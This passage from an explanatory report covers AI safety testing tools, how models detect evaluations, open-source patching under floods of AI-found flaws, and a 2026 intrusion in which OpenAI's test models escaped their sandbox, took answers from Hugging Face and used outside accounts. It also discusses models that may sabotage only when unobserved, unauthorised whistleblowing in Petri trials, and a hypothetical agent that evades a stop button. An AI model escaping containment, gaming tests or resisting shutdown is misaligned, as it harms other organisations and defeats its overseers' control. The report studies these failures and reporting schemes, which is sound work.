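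| Petri | Anthropic | no published count | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 117 (about February 2026) | Microsoft |
| garak | a project outside Nvidia's account | 71 (about February 2026), 99 (later in 2026) | Nvidia |

Petri is the clearest case of a company giving up control of a testing tool. On 8 May 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic wanted other companies to see the tool's results as neutral.

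Anthropic's announcement also listed Inspect among Meridian's tools, but in September 2026 Inspect's package record still named AISI as the author and the code was still in the British government's account. Inspect and Meridian are connected through JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and founded Meridian. The Python Package Index, a public catalogue of software, lists Inspect, Inspect Evals and two Petri add-ons under his account. Having the same people work on these tools makes them easier to fit together, but several nominally separate projects could suffer if a few people left.

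Inspect Evals has become less open to newcomers. By November 2026, Generality Labs accepted code changes only from contributors it had approved, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs showing it, or add a test to a public register while keeping the code elsewhere. Reviewing had been taking up more of the staff's time as the number of contributors grew, and the policy probably saves them a lot of it.

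Nvidia gained more control over garak when the code moved to its account. According to the installation notes, longtime users need to update their links because of the move. Nvidia can pay for steady upkeep, but its customers have no formal vote on what garak tests.

### When the model has seen the test

A published test can end up in the next model's training data. Suppose a model would get 60% of a 200-question test right without having seen it, but its training data included 50 of the questions with answers. If it gets those 50 right and 60% of the other 150, it scores 70% without being any better at the task.

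Publishing the software while keeping some questions private avoids much of this. Outsiders can still check how the software runs and marks the test, and developers cannot accidentally train on the private questions. Anthropic withholds some scenarios from its internal audits for this reason. However, outsiders then have to trust that the hidden questions are fair. Abbas and colleagues add that there is no standard way to share private test sets, which makes it difficult to obtain results for Inspect Evals. Researchers who test a model on its developer's servers also have to send the developer the questions, so secrecy depends on what the developer does with its records.

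A model can recognise a test even if the test is new and secret. Odd user behaviour or a tempting file that is suspiciously easy to find may reveal the test, and the model may then behave better than usual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues studied this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) while testing whether four models would sabotage AI safety research, and found that Petri's auditor could invent implausibly convenient tools and obviously fake results.

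AISI could fix this because Petri's code was open. The team copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into its own version of Petri. When it ran ordinary programming tasks this way, the best model could tell the transcripts from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests. Across all scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

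Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but acknowledged that a model might hold off on sabotage until it was confident that nobody would catch it. They also argued that suspicion is harmless when it comes from the strangeness of the task itself, because the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, so the test still predicts its behaviour. Fake-looking files are a bigger problem because they appear only in the test.

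Anthropic used this distinction in Petri 2.0. It rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. But Anthropic had hidden the opportunities for bad behaviour among routine material, so some models overlooked them. A more realistic test can therefore produce a better score simply because the model didn't notice the opportunity to misbehave.

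Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that can run a model with the instructions and software it has in real use. Better wording alone seems to do little to disguise a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that harmful scenarios and unnatural conversations revealed the tests even when individual messages looked genuine. Because a model may also recognise a test without saying so, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

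### Who decides what counts as safe

Whoever writes a shared test also decides which behaviour counts as bad. In Petri's first trial, some models tried to report wrongdoing at a fictional company without permission. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current AI systems, because they often misunderstand a situation and could leak private information. The trial supported that concern, as some models tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets. Still, a labour union might prefer a model that reports serious fraud to one that keeps quiet.

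The mix of scenarios can even change which model ranks better. Suppose model A scores 0.1 on flattery and 0.5 on unauthorised reporting, while model B scores 0.3 and 0.2, where lower is better. If 80% of the scenarios are about flattery and the rest about reporting, A averages 0.18 and B 0.28, so A ranks better. With 80% about reporting, B ranks better, at 0.22 to A's 0.42. Anthropic says Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios, but in this example the comparison depends on the mix too.

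Petri's users can write their own scenarios, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains how to replace the qualities that the judge scores. With a closed test, they would have to accept the author's choices. But most people keep the defaults, especially if they want to compare their results with published ones. Meridian can change the defaults it inherited from Anthropic, though each change makes older scores harder to compare with new ones.

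Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a shared collection of standard tests can affect everyone's research, and that relying on one collection could leave whole kinds of behaviour untested. It helps that AISI, Microsoft and Nvidia approach testing differently, even if some of their work overlaps.

A company that tests its models with a neutral tool can still choose which results to publish, so the tool does not guarantee a neutral test. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, had founded the nonprofit AVERI to campaign for independent safety audits of the leading AI companies. An independent auditor could save months by using Inspect or Petri, but it would need to write its own scenarios and keep some of them private.

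## Fixing open-source software when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them

Like the staff of Inspect Evals, maintainers of much more widely used software have too little time to review what strangers send them, and AI tools now produce security reports faster than people can check them. Anyone can copy a patch for free once a project has published it, but first someone who knows the code has to confirm the flaw, judge how dangerous it is and repair it without breaking anything else. Few people can do that for any one program.

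*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, handle reports of security flaws. Stenberg founded curl and still leads it. Someone on the team of seven maintainers usually answers a private report within an hour. Several of them then spend hours or days testing the claim, and they dismiss most reports. If the flaw is real, they agree on its severity with the reporter and write a first patch. Curl received three or four reports a week in September 2025 and about ten a day in late October 2026, according to a weekly update (Stenberg, 2026). If each report takes three hours of the team's combined time, the team's weekly work rose from about 10 hours to 210, or 30 hours for each maintainer.

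### From Heartbleed to Alpha-Omega

Companies began paying for some of this work after researchers revealed Heartbleed in April 2014. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for much of the web. A missing length check let anyone read parts of a server's memory, which might hold passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Thousands of companies depended on it, but none had a large enough stake to pay for it alone.

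Within weeks the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for developers and code audits at OpenSSL and other neglected projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, took over in 2020. In 2022, Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega, a fund that supports the most important projects directly and pays for automated scanning of many smaller ones.

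In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others granted a further $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That would employ about 42 engineers for one year at $300,000 each. ITOps Times reported that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said funding alone would not solve the problems AI tools were causing.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

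At first, maintainers mainly complained about the quality of AI-written reports. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, after a flood of poor ones, according to Poireault (2026) in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. A mistaken report took a few minutes to write and hours for maintainers to check, and the bounty encouraged people to keep submitting them. Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

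In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws, and OpenAI soon started similar programmes. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Poireault that maintainers have since had to deal with many relevant findings. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine a month to about 70.

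Many of the new reports repeat each other. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same tools and finding the same flaws. Finding a particular flaw is a best-shot good, meaning that one researcher's success is enough for everyone, so later reports of the same flaw only add work. Private reporting adds to the duplication because researchers cannot see what others have already sent.

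curl stopped handling minor flaws in private on 26 October, partly to cope with the volume of reports. Reporters must now post flaws of low or medium severity publicly, while serious ones stay confidential (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Over 90% of submissions in the last few years were not serious. Outsiders can now help to assess and describe minor flaws. Attackers can read the reports too, but minor flaws are of limited use to them.

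Other maintainers took a break. The team that handles security reports for the OpenJS Foundation's JavaScript projects stopped work from 17 September to 6 October, and no emergency occurred (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). The team still published 34 vulnerability entries in September, its highest monthly total so far. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work.

### Who pays and who gets the fix

Companies and the US government responded with at least seven programmes in 2026, not counting Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. The table draws mainly on Poireault, SecurityWeek and the organisers' announcements.

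| Programme | Who runs or pays for it | Who gets the fix, and when | Does it return to the public project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Partners fix their own software first; open-source users wait for a release | Yes, for flaws in open-source code |
| Daybreak (Patch the Planet) | OpenAI, with the security firm Trail of Bits | Everyone, when the project releases it | Yes |
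| Lightwell | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Red Hat's business customers | Not clear |
| Athena | Chainguard, with over two dozen companies | Aims to fix flaws before they become public | Planned to coordinate with the Linux Foundation |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation and 19 founding members | Everyone at release, with help for critical infrastructure | Yes, on the maintainers' terms |
| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's financial forum | Financial companies | Not clear |
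| Gold Eagle | US government agencies | Open-source projects and American critical infrastructure | Not clear |

The sums are hard to compare. Poireault puts the backing for Lightwell at $5 billion, but it is meant to serve Red Hat's paying customers. Anthropic had donated $4 million to open-source security organisations by August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It then announced a $35 million fund made up entirely of Claude credits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open source. OpenAI has also offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to a much wider group, including local governments and community banks.

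Credits pay for computing and cost an AI company less to give than cash. A maintainer can use them to have a model draft patches or weed out duplicates, but not to cover living expenses. In August more than 100 organisations signed an open letter whose requests to leading AI developers included "significant funding" for defence, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. OpenAI published the letter and Anthropic signed it, though the request in effect applied to them too.

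Gold Eagle, the coordination group the White House announced in July, is meant to create a clearing house for vulnerabilities so that participants do not duplicate each other's work. The White House said it would use existing government authorities and resources, which suggests little new money.

Akrites comes closest to a neutral host for the repair work. Its members share one response team, which is supposed to send each project a single confirmed report and a proposed fix. Members contribute engineers or money, and Alpha-Omega provides seed funding, though the Linux Foundation has not said how much. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as the "maintainer of last resort". One developer on a security mailing list had heard that it would also step in when existing maintainers were too slow. Wheeler (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied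 by pointing to the announcement, which limits the role to abandoned packages. There could still be disputes over whether a package is abandoned, for example if its only maintainer answers email twice a year.

Having several coordinators can also recreate the duplication they are supposed to end. Chainguard announced Athena less than two weeks before the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, and Chainguard belongs to both. On the Openwall (2026) mailing list, Albert Veli worried that Akrites would overlap with an existing private list that Linux distributors use to prepare fixes together. If a researcher reports a flaw to one group and a bank reports the same flaw to another, the maintainer gets two reports and possibly two conflicting patches, unless the groups share information.

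### How many flaws get repaired

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detailed results. The May figures come from Anthropic's dashboard as quoted on Openwall, and the November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The last column comes from the live counters on Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

| | Anthropic's scans, 22 May | Anthropic's scans, 2 November | Patch the Planet, late 2026 |
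|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws or issues reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Patched in the public project | 97 | 629 | 472 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% | 23% |

Between those two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. That estimate is probably too long, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic misses some fixes that projects publish without an announcement. The dashboard lists 37,966 candidate flaws in total, most of which nobody has reviewed.

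*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a far lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the larger figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, though it is still only an eighth of the reported flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

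Trail of Bits does more of the work that maintainers would otherwise have to do. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits engineers ask maintainers what help they want, then reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates, correct the severity and write a patch. Projects had accepted 472 of the 679 patches written so far, or 70%, but two-thirds of the programme's findings still needed a patch. One maintainer said that other AI-generated reports were usually right about a bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. The programme chose which testimonials to publish. It also works only with projects that applied or agreed to take part, so some of its lead over Anthropic may come from more willing partners.

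Companies patch flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), business customers used Claude to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for them. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic attributes the gap largely to companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

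#### Passing the checking to maintainers

Anthropic pays six outside firms to check its findings, but they cannot keep up. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, and Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings to maintainers. In October, Anthropic launched *OSS Scanner*, a free service for important projects willing to receive reports no human has checked. Anthropic recommends it to projects that can already keep up with confirmed serious flaws.

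curl joined, and on 5 November it received a single email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low and one medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By VulnCheck's count a few days later, curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. Only about a quarter of the reports it had assessed were therefore vulnerabilities, compared with the 94% that the outside firms confirmed.

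The two rates measure different things, because the firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers would never fix it. But the gap still shows how much checking maintainers have to do when reports arrive unreviewed. Stenberg is not resentful, since curl asked for the scan and other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

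### Whether cheap discovery makes users safer

Privately reporting a software flaw helps users only if the report leads to a repair, and it can harm them if it delays a more urgent repair.

Suppose a project's maintainers can handle 20 reports a month. They used to get ten, two of them about serious flaws, and they fixed both. With AI tools, they now get 100 reports a month, six of them about serious flaws. If they take reports in order of arrival, they get through a fifth of them and fix an average of 1.2 serious flaws a month. That is 40% fewer than before, even though three times as many are reported. To fix as many as before, at least one report in ten would have to be about a serious flaw.

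If someone reliably picks out the six serious reports, the maintainers can fix all of them and have time for 14 others. Paying for good sorting may therefore help users more than paying for another scan. AI tools can't yet do this well on their own. Severity ratings hardly help if almost every flaw is rated urgent. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

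Not looking for flaws is also risky. Anthropic's ledger marks more than 1,600 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates. Some may repeat Anthropic's own findings, but if other researchers found many of the rest independently, criminals with similar models could too. VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two, which it takes as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number might also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers had much chance to use them.

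A published patch also reveals where the flaw was, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. A hospital that takes 30 days to install updates was fairly safe when attackers needed 40 days to exploit a patched flaw. If they now need two days, it is exposed for 28. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, wants Akrites to judge its success by how many systems have installed a patch, which none of the published totals measures.

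### Early access for selected companies

Some organisations get the strongest AI models before others, and some get help with a patch before the public does. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic later added about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Restricting the model to partners made access a club good. Anthropic's reason for the restriction was that an open release would also have helped attackers. Some partners make software that billions of people use, so many outsiders benefit from their repairs. But a small company with its own unusual software gets nothing until it can scan that software too.

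Since August, Anthropic has let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan code they own and receive suggested patches, but not give the model other instructions. Open-source projects can get free scans, so their main barrier is now finding the time to deal with the results.

Outsiders have had to take much of Glasswing's success on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash (a fingerprint) of the details, then reveals the details after the disclosure period. Anyone can then check that the two match, so Anthropic cannot secretly change an old finding. The ledger does not cover what partners find and fix in their own products.

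Giving selected users a patch early is harder to justify. Suppose a power company needs ten days to test an update and attackers need two days to exploit a published patch. If everyone gets the patch at once, the company is exposed for eight days. An eight-day head start removes that gap. A clinic that also needs ten days but gets no head start is still exposed for eight days after publication. It also gets the patch eight days later than it could have, and during that time anyone who already knows about the flaw could use it to attack the clinic.

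Giving more organisations early access to a patch protects more of them but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the patch, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 organisations and 87% with 200. After a leak, a clinic without early access would face attacks before it could download the fix. Early access is most defensible when it is short and nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon, but AI tools are making quick rediscovery more likely.

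A club can still produce a public good if its patches go back to the original project. Akrites has promised this, and companies have a practical reason to want it. A bank that repairs only its own copy of a program has to reapply the patch to each new version, while a patch in the public project becomes part of every later version. A company that sells repaired copies has less reason to give its patches away quickly, because customers pay it partly for fixes that the free version lacks.

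## The Hugging Face intrusion and the Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data sets, found that leading commercial models would not help it investigate an attack, so its staff used a model they could run on their own machines. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia cited the episode as a reason to launch the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for sharing tools that protect software and AI agents.

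### An attack by models taking a test

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Over a weekend, the system accessed some internal data sets and obtained several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and data sets.

To work out what the agents had done, staff wanted language models to read a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading commercial models on the providers' servers, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The text alone doesn't show whether someone is investigating an attack or planning one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. With its help they reconstructed the timeline,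 traced which credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They estimated that this took hours instead of days. Running the model themselves also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype could hack, and had relaxed their safeguards for the test. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a way online and took test answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI later found that they had also used four accounts on other services. It shut down the prototype, brought in the security company CrowdStrike and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

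The attackers were therefore closed models whose developer had loosened their restrictions. The case is good evidence that safeguards on commercial models can obstruct a defender responding to an intrusion. It is weaker evidence about the quality of open models, because Hugging Face did not publish a comparison between GLM-5.2 and a commercial model with relaxed safeguards.

Later accounts gave GLM-5.2 a bigger role. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits it with helping to contain the intrusion, whereas Hugging Face described using it only for analysis and listed countermeasures such as closing the flaw, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

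### From 40 members to 120 in eight days

Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July with nearly 40 technology companies, including Microsoft, Cisco, Adobe and SAP, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. The timing was partly political. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions on such models. The alliance was a lobbying effort from the start as well as a way to share tools, and Nvidia used its launch post to urge policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and to warn against blanket restrictions.

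By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon and Visa, whereas No More Ransom took a year to reach 109 partners. Growth then seems to have slowed sharply, since Nvidia's list had 122 names in October. That list includes both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and both IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

On 2 September the Linux Foundation, which had joined at the launch, announced that it was taking over the alliance from Nvidia. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reported that the foundation wanted the new governance to help companies collaborate across industries. Nvidia's competitors might not have wanted to build up a project that Nvidia controlled, and the transfer removed that objection. It is less clear who makes decisions now, since the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed no board or budget in early September.

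OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join, and Muncaster found no clear explanation. The Stack reported that Anthropic stayed out because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about people using open-weight models as weapons. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) connects his views to a separate open letter, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's reason for staying out of the alliance is therefore uncertain.

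Google, OpenAI and Meta signed Huang's letter but are not on Nvidia's list of alliance members, so opposition to open models doesn't easily explain their absence. Google has an indirect connection through Wiz, a member security company that it agreed to buy in 2025. Z.ai, which made the model that Hugging Face used, is not on the list either.

### What joining required

On its website, the alliance invites members to contribute tools, models or research, to work on shared standards and to help shape guidance for regulators, but the site lists no minimum contribution or dues. Akrites, the Linux Foundation's repair project, asked for more from its founding members, who committed engineers, security expertise and funding, according to the Linux Foundation. VirusTotal required companies to contribute a scanner before they could receive automated results. Because joining the alliance required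 so little of companies, the speed of its growth is weak evidence of how much work members will do.

Some members did offer something. Nvidia's launch post and its *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* together name 23 organisations with contributions, including Nvidia itself. That is almost a fifth of the membership, compared with the nine of 109 partners that had supplied No More Ransom's tools after a year. The posts give only a selection, so the real number may be higher. But the contributions vary a good deal in how new and how free they are:

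| Contribution | Member | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | Scans models for weaknesses | Already public before the alliance |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates test attacks on AI systems | Public since February 2024 |
| NOOA | Nvidia | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace | New at the launch |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Labels unsafe text and images | New on 4 August |
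| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Supplies digitally signed patches | Meant for Red Hat's business customers |
| Grok model weights | SpaceXAI | Would let anyone run the Grok models | Promised at the launch |

Other offers were less concrete. Akamai, which runs a large network for delivering websites, offered insights from its research reports, and the login company Okta was still developing its examples of how to control what agents can access.

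Contributions also overlapped. Capital One, Cloudflare, Visa, Microsoft and Wiz each offered an AI system for finding flaws in software. Nvidia describes only the first three as open source. Five such systems may suit different users, but open-source maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Visa's tool also helps with repairs, where the shortage is greater.

The Linux Foundation mostly took over the alliance itself and its main joint project, a draft set of rules for reporting accidents with AI agents. Nvidia still maintains garak and Microsoft still maintains PyRIT, so the move did not give the tools a neutral host, and either company could neglect its tool while the alliance carried on.

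### The draft rules for reporting AI incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports about AI security incidents, look for recurring failures and publish ways to prevent them. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, which the alliance opened for public comment on 4 August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

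#### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the main terms. Members would have to report when an AI system got into another organisation's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live system after the AI's operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses.

According to the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and an AI system's belief that it was in a simulation would not exempt the event either. A rule limited to deliberate attacks might have excluded the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's models were trying to pass a test when they broke in. The models' use of accounts on other services would probably be reportable too, even where they only read what was there.

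Members would have to preserve evidence such as prompts, the agent's recorded steps, its tool use and its permissions. TinyFish, a technology company, objects in its newsletter that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents institutions can see. Under the rules, the duty to report depends on what the AI did, so the objection overstates the list's formal role, but a company that keeps poor records may never discover that it has something to report.

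#### Who would be told, and when

SAFE would be open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The table combines the deadlines reported by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive. The last column applies them to the Hugging Face case as if they ran from 16 July, when Hugging Face published its account.

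| Deadline | Step | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations | 16 July or soon after |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 19 July |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report | 22 July |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 15 August |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs | 14 October |

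OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, a day before the confidential report would have been due. In practice, the reporting period would probably have started earlier, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion some days before disclosing it. Still, the schedule seems achievable even for an unusual incident. The 30-day report has the weakest deadline, because security, legal and investigative concerns could all delay it, and a company that wanted to avoid embarrassment could probably obtain legal advice to wait.

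#### What SAFE would publish

SAFE's own reviews would cover everything involved in a failure, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use, the people supervising it and the software it depended on. Where appropriate, SAFE could then turn confidential reports into shared defensive artifacts: tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies, recommended settings and guidance on responding to incidents.

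Suppose three companies report that an agent kept working after its operator pressed "stop", because it had started a second process that the stop button did not control. SAFE could publish a test that starts such a process and checks whether the button ends it. Other companies could run the test without learning which three had the problem.

#### The comparison with aviation

The alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes confidentially. As TinyFish points out, those reports go to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintended violation can usually avoid a penalty.

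Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can observe everything the model does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Flight recorders are mainly used in a different system, accident investigation, where officials have the legal power to demand evidence. SAFE would ask companies for similarly detailed evidence, but their participation would be voluntary. Anonymity would also be harder than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few companies whose models could have broken into Hugging Face.

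The draft has no safe harbour to legally protect companies that report incidents, and the presence of government observers may make some companies even more cautious. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but they may be less willing once they have an incident of their own to report.

Suppose an agent at one company nearly breaks into a supplier's network, and nobody outside the company knows. Suppose also that reporting it would cost the company $200,000 in legal work and lost business, but would save each of SAFE's 120 members $20,000 by helping them fix the same weakness. The group would gain $2.4 million, twelve times the cost of the report, but the company would gain only $20,000, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet. When an agent does break in, the victim may well find out anyway,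 so the company gains less by keeping quiet. SAFE is therefore likely to have the most trouble collecting reports of near misses, which are also the incidents its members can learn from with the least harm.

#### Where SAFE stood in late 2026

SAFE was still a draft when the alliance updated its website in early September. By early December the alliance did not appear to have adopted final rules, and no SAFE report or recommendation seemed to be public. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, were not in the group that wrote SAFE. One company's security chief told Muncaster that the major developers needed to be "at the table". SAFE could still be useful without them, because thousands of other companies run agents, but it would miss accidents that happen while the most capable models are in testing. It could also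 compete for reports with the government's planned AI-ISAC.

### Whether defenders need open models

The alliance argues that defenders need capable models that they can inspect, change and run on their own computers. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because no provider could block the work and sensitive evidence stayed inside the company. A defender with its own copy of a model can also train it for a particular job, as CrowdStrike has done with one of Nvidia's open models.

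#### Attackers can download them too

A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 told Muncaster that once a model runs on someone's own hardware, that person can modify or remove its safety controls. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models but replies that determined attackers will find powerful AI anyway. That is true of some attackers, such as well-funded governments, but the argument is less convincing for a small criminal group that could not get a strong model any other way.

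According to Capital Brief, Amodei disputes the claim that "broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attacks", though his wording allows that it may sometimes do so. Writing for Anthropic, he argued that testing should be used to determine whether open models add risk, and that it would have to be global to work. He also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026).

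The two sides disagree less about models that are already public. Criminals can use GLM-5.2 whether or not Hugging Face does, so a company that refuses to use it gives up the benefit without making anyone safer. Amodei similarly said that banning Chinese open models would do little because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Deciding whether to release the next, more capable model is harder, since a release could give some attackers an ability they don't yet have.

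#### Access for verified defenders

AI companies could instead let verified defenders use closed models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. Vetting addresses the original problem because the provider can consider who is asking as well as what the text contains. The provider can also withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

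The main difficulty is timing. Hugging Face learned that it needed different access in the middle of an investigation, when even a two-day approval process would have taken more time than the model saved. Companies can apply in advance, but many won't think to do so until they are attacked. Vetted access also doesn't keep evidence private. If Hugging Face had sent its log to OpenAI for analysis, it would have given the evidence, including its own credentials, to the company whose models had attacked it. Both companies might have been unaware of this at first.

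Open models have practical barriers too. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small company without powerful hardware could analyse such an attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "Sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Even if that is right, the company would have to buy the machines and set up the model before an attack. For a company with no security staff, a vetted service on someone else's servers may be easier.

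The case for releasing a new open model depends partly on how many companies vetted access reaches. Suppose 1,000 companies a year have to investigate a serious attack, and vetted access reaches 600 of them. If an open model saves each of the other 400 companies $50,000, it saves $20 million. If attackers also use the model for ten additional attacks that cost $1 million each, the release has a net benefit of $10 million. If vetted access reached 900 companies instead, the model would save only $5 million, and the release would have a net cost of $5 million. Nobody has reliable figures for the savings or the additional attacks, and the example leaves out the value of keeping evidence private.

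Defenders can use both open and closed models, and the alliance wants them to. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident. A company could apply now for vetted access to a closed model and keep an open model for evidence that must not leave its network.

### Who gains from open models

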